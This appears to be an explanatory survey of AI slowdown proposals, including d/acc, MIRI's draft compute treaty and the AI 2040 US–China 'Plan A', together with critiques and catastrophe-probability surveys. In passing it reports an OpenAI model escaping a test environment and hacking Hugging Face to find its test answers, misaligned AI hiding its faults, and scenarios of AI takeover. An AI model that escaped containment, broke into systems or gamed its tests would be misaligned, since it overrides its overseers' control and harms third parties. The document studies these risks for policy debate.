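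### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's programme, d/acc, doesn't depend on stopping anyone. The "d" stands for several words, including decentralized, democratic and defensive. He wants faster technological progress in general, but most of all in technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. In July 2026 he gave a list of priorities, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes:

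- Formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says), cryptography, and secure, open hardware. These leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit.
- Pandemic resistance and other defensive biotechnology, which work against natural and engineered diseases alike.
- Secure supplies of food and other basics, so that an attack that succeeds does less damage.
- Better ways for the public to work out what is true, which make people harder to deceive.
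- Physical security that doesn't concentrate power.

Buterin thinks these projects are clearly worth doing however fast AI advances. If progress is slow, people still get safer software and fewer epidemics. If it is fast, there are fewer easy ways for an AI system or its user to cause a disaster. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly concludes that technology that helps people find the truth and cooperate looks valuable under nearly every vision it covers. AI could also make some defences easier to build. Aguirre expected it to extend formal verification to much larger programs, and AI's recent success with mathematical proofs makes that more likely.

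It is harder to see how defence could hold against a superintelligence. If a country has 1,000 critical systems and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them survive is 37 per cent. Secure supplies help a country cope when a few systems fail.

Scher and colleagues also object that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, AI may learn to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them. A superintelligence could also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

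Defences of this kind are also designed against outside attackers. In *AI 2027*, the government and the economy come to depend on the AI system before it turns on people, so it has little need to break in. Mowshowitz thinks d/acc is worth doing but won't be enough if superintelligence arrives, and says Buterin realizes this.

### Agreeing in advance when to slow down

This is why Buterin hasn't ruled out a slowdown. He proposed his list of trigger events in response to *AI 2040*, the plan for a US–China agreement that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July. The list includes a pandemic, mass unemployment and an incident involving "slaughterbots", small autonomous weapons that hunt people. One event wouldn't be enough. Several within an agreed period would make it harder to dismiss the side whose predictions had come true, though they wouldn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

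He also prefers a system in which any of several powers can pause everyone's AI, including its own, to one in which a few powers can cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. He would like social media to help ordinary people find such bargains without going through governments and large companies. He admits that this is probably naive, but says the same of every plan he has seen for dealing with superintelligence.

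All three triggers are harms, so the dangerous system may already exist by the time one of them happens. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what people train next.

Faster AI research would be an earlier trigger, but many sceptics expect AI to improve quickly without causing a catastrophe, so it would give them no reason to think they were wrong. Most of the events that would persuade them would come late.

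### The draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Some 50 to 100 models had already used more than that by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

| Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| New models | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring above 10²² |
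| Further training of existing models | A ban above 10²³ operations |
| Monitored training | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Chips | Within 120 days, all clusters more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) go into declared facilities |
| Research | Bans or monitoring for work on more efficient general AI, better AI chips, and training methods that evade the limits |
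| Exceptions | Medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other uses that officials consider safe |
| Control | A council that starts with the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Countries outside the treaty | No AI chips from members; sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt dangerous projects |

People could keep using existing AI models, as long as inspectors could check that the chips weren't running prohibited training. Scher and colleagues want a global treaty because others would soon catch up with anyone who stopped alone. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

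They acknowledge that the world would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose secrets, and an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They also call research bans "normally a bad idea". They still think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. There is also no political will for the treaty yet, so the draft includes a plan to introduce it in stages.

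The halt would end only after alignment researchers had succeeded for years and the world had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate it. At that starting risk, the best delay under Bostrom's formula, which counts only people alive now, is never more than about 19 months, however quickly research reduces the risk. A halt of several decades therefore makes sense mainly to people who also care about future generations, or who think the risk is far above 10 per cent.

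### How long a ban could last

A limit on compute weakens as researchers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long the treaty's limits would hold at that rate and at two slower ones, assuming the savings are the same for models of every size.

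| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁷ do now | Years until 10²² achieve what 10²⁴ do now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By a factor of 3 | 6 | 4 |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 17 | 11 |
| By a factor of 1.1 | 72 | 48 |

The last column matters because 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would go unmonitored, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. After about four years at the historical rate, a small group could use such a cluster to train a model in a week that is as capable as one trained at today's 10²⁴ limit. Officials could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible.

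Chips are also getting cheaper, by about 30 per cent a year for a given amount of computing performance, according to a study Aguirre cites. At that rate, chips that cost $500,000 now would cost about $84,000 in five years and $14,000 in ten. He accepts that the caps he proposes will become harder to maintain and may need to be tighter.

How long the treaty can last therefore depends mostly on its research ban. Slowing the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of three to 1.5 would nearly triple the time available. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar advance in an unmonitored laboratory could use up much of the time the treaty provides.

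Advances in AI have also made the problem harder since August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. A treaty that let companies keep running their best models would have to stop those models from doing forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues were unsure how hard it would be to monitor for this. The treaty also couldn't recall models that anyone can already download.

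*AI 2040* sympathizes with a complete shutdown but expects such an agreement to be unstable, according to Mowshowitz. It proposes letting AI advance slowly and sharing the gains, so that countries have a reason to stay in the agreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts the plan would work, because people who study alignment with AI's help are likely to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying it, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down.

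## AI 2040: a US–China agreement to slow down

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of more capable general AI, rather than halt it as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. The agreement comes a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived and delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the aim is to spread the development over perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

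The team calls its recommendation "Plan A". The PDF is 90 pages long, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, and more than a dozen supplements cover the details. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the text, explains that the story has the American government make only good decisions, while everyone else acts as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The story therefore tests whether the plan could survive an uncooperative China, but not whether American politics could produce it. The team gives anything like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

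### The four principles

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

- Buy time. Countries forbid a rapid intelligence explosion, so AI improves every year but at something like its past pace.
- Publish research. Companies disclose nearly everything about how they train AI, though customers' conversations stay private.
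- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no president or handful of chief executives controls all the most capable systems. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two principles, because rivals can catch up with a leader that moves slowly and publishes its methods.
- Keep progress reversible. The world goes on making chips during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later would be faster than the one the agreement stopped. Each side must therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement.

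The second principle is the most radical. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it roughly as letting everyone see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment any AI researcher can run. Only the trained models, customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information stay secret.

That post is by an employee of METR, which recently assessed the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. METR had to show in advance that each question was about misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. For months, only a few people inside METR could discuss the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the staff whether they know of any unlocked doors. If research were public, outsiders could find problems nobody had thought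 to ask about. But the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead.

A co-author of the plan compares three degrees of openness in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The figures are rough guesses.

| Version | Who sees the research | Progress a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
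| Total transparency | Everyone | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Isolated auditors, who publish what both countries agree to release | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Isolated auditors, who send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The 38 per cent assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, of which 67 per cent leaks, and half from training compute, of which 10 per cent leaks through stolen models. (The post labels the 67 per cent as the share that stays safe, but its totals work only if that is the share that leaks.)

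Total transparency is also hard to reconcile with the fourth principle, because a government can't make people forget a published algorithm the way it can destroy a data centre. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that, given how uncertain the right policy is, it would be better to choose reversible measures.

### From finding the chips to the handover

The first step is to control the supply of chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Under the plan, the companies sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much power to hide, and investigators trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators would find about 98.5 per cent of all chips.

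Both countries then move these chips into licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

A secret project could still use chips that nobody finds. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, one of the plan's authors wrote that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the agreement. In the team's model, it has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The co-author who compared the degrees of openness is more worried, and estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a secret project overtakes the legal ones or is about to.

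From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems up to a shared ceiling, which the United States and China raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Each government supervises its own companies and watches what the others allow, because there is no global regulator.

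In the plan's example of a dispute, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Kokotajlo replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that open research and a credible deterrent would still be a big improvement on the present. That may be true, but a government is less likely to expose its economy to a rival if it doesn't know how the two will settle their disagreements.

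Most progress during the slowdown is supposed to come from more chips instead of better algorithms. Governments can count and guard chips, whereas secret projects can use published algorithms. Extra compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs. For example, if AI that reasons in a form people can't read were banned, developers could reach the same ability with larger models that think in plain text. The co-author calls this loss of efficiency a "safety tax", and considers the willingness to accept it more important than the length of the slowdown. A long pause that came too early might produce safety research that doesn't apply to later systems. Much of the work from before the transformer, for instance, would be useless today.

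In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Safety during the pause depends mainly on containing these systems, because they may not be fully aligned.

The pause is meant to give people time to solve alignment. They first try to make the expert-level systems honest and cooperative, even if they can't guarantee this in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems then look for ways to build AI that people can understand thoroughly, or even prove to be safe. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

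In theory, those researchers would do 100 billion years of human-speed thinking every year, but progress would be much slower than that suggests because extra labour brings diminishing returns, as it does for OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo still expects the work to take more than a few months, because misaligned systems may hide their faults and developers will probably have to stop and retrain several times. If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to last indefinitely.

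If it is solved, governments hand over some of their most dangerous powers to AI in about 2040. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles, for example, and would refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. In the story, AI systems start building superintelligence soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten adds that people should let the AI systems wait until 2100 if they say they need that long.

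In an epilogue, everyone gets a share of the universe, which they can keep or sell, and slavery and torture are banned everywhere. One commenter worried that religious believers would tell an obedient AI to keep them faithful forever, which would lock in their beliefs without any government imposing it. One of the plan's authors told another reader that, by this stage, people should mostly leave such problems to AI, but conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy might be very difficult.

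### A slowdown with an economic boom

Even with the slowdown, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. According to a footnote that one reader quotes, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average growth of 70 per cent a year. Countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year and keep AI-run industry in special zones that they can all inspect.

The limit is meant to prevent a new arms race. Suppose two rival countries start with economies of the same size, and one grows 150 per cent a year while the other grows 100 per cent. Each year the first economy becomes 2.5 times as large and the second doubles, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.25. After ten years, the first economy is about 9 times as large as the second (1.25¹⁰). The slower country's economy is over 1,000 times its original size, but its rival could still easily defeat it.

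| Faster economy's yearly growth | Slower economy's yearly growth | Ratio after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 85% | 2.2 |
| 150% | 100% | 9.3 |

Governments auction permits for automation and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. It rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy growing 85 per cent a year would expand 3.4-fold. The dividend can rise this fast because it is tied to compute, which becomes abundant much faster than houses or land. So the $1.6 million is a poor guide to how much better people would live.

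In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need, including new homes built by robots. He finds the social effects harder to predict, but thinks today's political factions would collapse and new ideologies would replace many of the old ones. These changes would lag behind the technology because people would still think at their usual speed.

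Drago and Laine's reasoning implies that a government funded by automation permits has little need for its citizens. Plan A relies on voters keeping enough power to demand the dividend, with help from AI forecasters they have learned to trust. Open research and competition among many AI companies should make it harder for any one group to manipulate elections. These measures protect people's votes, but they don't make the economy depend on people's work again.

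Mowshowitz considers the growth figures too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would work with much less growth. But a smaller boom would pay for a smaller dividend and give countries less reason to stay in the agreement.

### Why the authors reject the alternatives

The AI Futures Project also sketches four other plans.

| Plan | What happens | Why the authors prefer Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
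| B: Fight China | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time | Fewer countries and companies have advanced AI, and a country that is falling behind may go to war |
| C: Burn the lead | The leading developer spends its lead on safety | A few months are probably too short to solve alignment |
| D: Race | Companies build superintelligence as fast as they can | People probably lose control of AI, or a few people gain control of everyone else |
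| S: Shut it all down | Countries stop AI progress | The agreement is harder to reach and less likely to last |

The choice between a slowdown and a full halt is the closest call. One member of the team estimates that any international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, a 30-year halt would have only a one-in-eight chance of lasting. The history of arms control partly supports this pessimism. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

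Waiting has other risks. A longer delay gives a secret project with hidden chips more time to succeed, and better technology eventually lets small groups train dangerous systems. Astral Codex Ten also raises concerns about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent.

But Plan A lasts about 11 years, so it has roughly the same 50% chance of failing before the handover. If it did fail, the world would have far more chips by then. One commenter on *AI 2040* therefore suggested that a full halt should shrink chip production and ban research on more efficient chips, so that the next race would start slowly if the halt failed.

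### Stockpiled compute

Tom Davidson makes a similar criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan would increase the world's compute about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take less time if the agreement broke down later, as the table shows.

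| Agreement breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Published but forbidden algorithms would add to the danger, because anyone who broke the agreement could start using them immediately.

*AI 2040* addresses this problem with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also need regular permission from the rival to keep running. If the agreement collapses, neither country can defend its data centres, so each has a reason to destroy them before the other can seize them. Both then return to reserves of chips that match the balance of power before the agreement. An earlier proposal, Mutually Assured AI Malfunction,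 was based on a similar idea, and one of its authors complained that *AI 2040* gave it no credit.

Davidson doubts that this would work in practice. Detecting a violation could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. The country that broke the agreement might also have disabled the shutdown system and sent troops to defend its data centres.

His biggest doubt is whether a country would destroy a cheater's data centres, knowing it would lose its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a country from attacking first. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from responding to cheating. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds, in a follow-up comment, that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may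 disagree about whether a piece of AI research is dangerous.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. That might make the threat credible, but it would give AI control over one of the plan's most dangerous decisions well before 2040.

Davidson leans towards starting by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, though he isn't sure this is safer. If it proved unsafe, countries could add chips later, but if they built up a huge stock of valuable chips first, nobody would want to destroy it. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak more easily, and that without extra compute, developers may have to rely sooner on AI that reasons in a form people can't read.

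The stockpile matters more if the default is less dangerous. Speeding up an intelligence explosion makes little difference if it would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, but if the default risk is only 10 per cent, Plan A could make matters much worse. Years of alignment research would partly offset this, because people would know more when the race restarted. *Five counterintuitive insights* says that the extra compute could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all, and that preparing to destroy that compute is therefore essential.

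### Whether either government would agree

The plan predicts that China will sign because it is losing the race. The critical essay questions this. It estimates that American models lead by perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other industries. A confident, rising power might not think it needs such an intrusive agreement. Mowshowitz reports a further doubt, that China might accept equality but not permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent.

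Kokotajlo replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China catches up, the United States will want one more. But both have to want it at the same time, and the best moment might be when each thinks it could lose.

Davidson, by contrast, worries that the agreement would help China too much. China would gain compute and see American algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China's industrial strength might help it win the race. He thinks this could put the whole world under one dictator, but he still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

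American politics may be just as difficult. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an American government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over. Canadian voters would also have to accept thousands of Chinese data centres located where the United States could easily destroy them.

Richard Ngo, who advised on the plan, objects to treating the race with China as the starting point. He expects AI to disrupt both countries' domestic politics long before superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious. Assuming that a race is inevitable could also help cause one. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan has to address that view. But Kokotajlo has moved towards Ngo's position and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies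 first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

### Surveillance

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian but its proposals are "profoundly authoritarian". He argues that the proposals violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz replies that free countries already impose intrusive rules, such as requiring people to report their income for tax, without becoming dictatorships.

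The critical essay warns that the plan would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AI to do, at a time when businesses and politicians depend on AI for nearly everything. Services that promise not to keep users' data could use at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Services with a weaker promise could use 100 million, and those with no promise 100 billion. At these limits, services with the strongest promise would have about a millionth of the total computing power.

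Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on new open models. He thinks every alternative except a full halt would lead to worse surveillance, because fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. That comparison is fair, but another commenter pointed out that governments able to carry out Plan A could just as easily do so without the privacy rules. The plan includes an elaborate deterrent against either country cheating the other, but nothing comparable to stop a government from spying on its own citizens.

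Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a real risk of losing control, and AI systems plausibly inclined to act against people. The acceleration in autumn 2026 is relevant to the first, and the attack by OpenAI's agents is relevant to the other two, though neither is conclusive.

### The pace of the handover

Nate Soares calls the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, despite his doubts about using AI to study alignment. If that research produced a wrong answer, the error would matter most at the handover, when people give up powers they may never recover. The option to extend the pause helps only if someone notices the error in time. Soares doubts that people would heed a warning to stop when they could go on to build superintelligence.

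Ngo thinks that even if the experts are right, the handover comes too quickly for most citizens to understand the change, let alone consent to it. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and the handover follows in 2040. He also complains that the plan mixes forecast with recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the authors want a handover in 2040, consider it the most realistic of the good outcomes, or think it is the easiest to win support for. He advised them to remove all dates after the agreement.

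Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions. Mowshowitz adds that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, but he thinks a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have first attacked it for lacking them. Dates do make it easier to see whether the steps fit together, but a date in the title looks like a deadline, and the plan's safety depends on people being willing to miss it.

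The date of the agreement may be a more urgent problem. In the story it comes in 2029, but by November 2026 the same forecasters expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The monitoring technology alone would take one to two years. *Additional research for Plan A*, published the day after the plan, lists open questions about whether the plan is feasible and desirable. Kokotajlo also wants governments to start now with smaller measures, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring AI companies to use about 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, which would leave about 20 per cent for research.

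## How likely a good outcome is thought to be

People who publish probabilities about advanced AI often answer different questions. Some estimate how likely governments are to adopt a particular plan, some how likely a catastrophe is if they do, and some how likely humanity is to die out by a certain year. A good outcome is less likely than just avoiding disaster.

### The odds behind AI 2040

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under such a plan. He worries most that regulators will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and approve it, probably early on, while they are still learning. His next concern is that the agreement will break down, perhaps because of a war unrelated to AI. The AI Futures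 Project still calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

Kokotajlo's estimates change with the news. He became more hopeful about policy after an alarming alignment failure in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. On Lawfare's podcast in August, the host said that Kokotajlo had since raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, an all-out race, from 30 to 20 per cent.

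Hamamoto reports a fuller comparison by Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. The table gives the chance of each plan happening as a range of estimates from five of the authors. The other two columns are Lifland's own estimates, which assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

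| Plan | Chance of happening | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: US–China slowdown | 3–15% | 28% | 42% |
| B: Sabotage China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: Slow down through US regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 25% |
| C: Leading company spends its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% | 20% |
| D: Race | 25–50% | 75% | 10% |

The range for Plan A is lower than the 5 to 20 per cent above, possibly because it leaves out agreements that merely resemble the plan.

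The table gives an estimate of the overall risk of takeover. The midpoints of the ranges are 9, 11.5, 16.5, 15 and 37.5 per cent, which add up to 89.5. Multiplying each midpoint by that plan's takeover risk gives 2.5 + 5.8 + 9.1 + 9.0 + 28.1, or 54.5 per cent. The other 10.5 per cent covers everything else that could happen, including a complete shutdown. The overall risk is 57 per cent if those cases are as safe as Plan A, and 62 per cent if they are as dangerous as Plan D.

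The same method gives a 19 to 22 per cent chance of a great future. In the remaining fifth or so of cases, AI doesn't take over but the future isn't great either, perhaps because a dictator controls the AI.

This view combines one person's risks with the midpoints of five people's ranges, so it may not exactly match any one author's. More than half of the takeover risk comes from Plan D, and the authors disagree about that plan more than the table shows. Kokotajlo thinks a race would have a 90 per cent chance of ending in AI takeover, while Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, puts the chance at 45 per cent. Lifland's figures give a risk of 61 per cent across the five plans. Replacing his figure for the race with Kokotajlo's raises this to 67 per cent, and replacing it with Greenblatt's lowers it to 48 per cent.

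In his August revision, Kokotajlo took 10 percentage points from Plan D. If 3 of those points go to Plan A and the other 7 go to plans about as risky as C+, the overall risk falls by only about 3 points, by Lifland's figures.

### Greenblatt's different alphabet

Greenblatt (2025) had already published his own estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which sorts futures by how much political will there is to make AI safe. His estimates of takeover risk range from 7 per cent with the most political will to 75 per cent with the least. His lettered plans don't correspond exactly to those in *AI 2040*.

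| Letter | Greenblatt's plan | *AI 2040*'s plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years | A US–China deal delays superintelligence until 2040 |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work | The United States sabotages China's projects |
| C | The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | The leading company uses some of its lead |
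| D | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power for safety | Companies race but spend at least 1 per cent of resources on safety |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Not one of the main plans; Lifland uses the letter for a race with less than 1 per cent spent on safety |

Greenblatt's estimate for Plan E is 75 per cent, and Lifland gave the same figure for Plan D. Estimates may differ even where a letter refers to roughly the same plan. Greenblatt gave his Plan A a 7 per cent risk of takeover, while *AI 2040* gives individual authors' estimates of 19 to 30 per cent for its own Plan A.

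Greenblatt's estimate of the overall risk depends heavily on how likely he thinks each level of political will is. If only the two extremes were possible, the risk would be 41 per cent with equal odds and 68 per cent with a one-in-ten chance of the best case. He advises people to concentrate on his Plans C and D, where much depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

### A hundred war games

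Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research and cover about a year. They usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, the AI systems at several companies warned that they might be unable to align their successors, and the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster.

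These games offer evidence about how people behave in a race, but not about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned.

About ten games started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, however, countries limited computing power without opening up research, so researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

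Three failures in ten games would match the authors' estimates well, but the sample is so small that a true failure rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent would fit that result.

### What larger surveys found

Surveys of AI researchers show less pessimism. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and someone can reasonably consider that danger far too high while still expecting AI to go well.

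In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Months of debate between the two groups did little to narrow the gap.

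Both groups in the tournament also forecast short-term AI progress, and both underestimated it. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust both groups' expectations of slow progress, but only weak evidence about extinction, which also depends on the systems' goals and how people respond.

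In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 1,013 AI experts in the United States and 5,410 American adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts said AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Are good outcomes more likely than bad? | 68% yes |
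| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Pew, 2024 | AI experts | Will AI be good for the United States over 20 years? | 56% yes |
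| Pew, 2024 | American adults | Will AI be good for the United States over 20 years? | 17% yes |

AI Impacts has since repeated its survey, and its 2026 report covers 1,580 researchers. But they answered in December 2024, according to Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, before the acceleration of 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the question changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause this outcome, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Describing how the disaster would happen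 probably made it easier to imagine.

A person whose answer can double when the question is reworded doesn't have a precise probability in mind, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent in two surveys may mean very little. Wording can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.38 and 60 per cent.

Different definitions explain some of the variation in these estimates. The tournament figures are for extinction, so they don't count a future in which AI rules over a surviving population or a few people hold all the power. The experts' median rises from 3 per cent for extinction to 12 per cent for the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters' median rises from 0.38 to about 2 per cent. Lifland's figures cover takeover by misaligned AI, whether or not it kills everyone. Globaia warns that published figures for "p(doom)", the informal name for the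 probability of an AI catastrophe, also differ in their time horizons and conditions.

Forecasts that cover different periods are hard to compare. A 3 per cent risk spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.04 per cent a year. But people who worry about AI takeover expect most of the danger to come in the few years when AI overtakes people. If they are right, an even rate would greatly understate the risk in those years and overstate it in the decades after.

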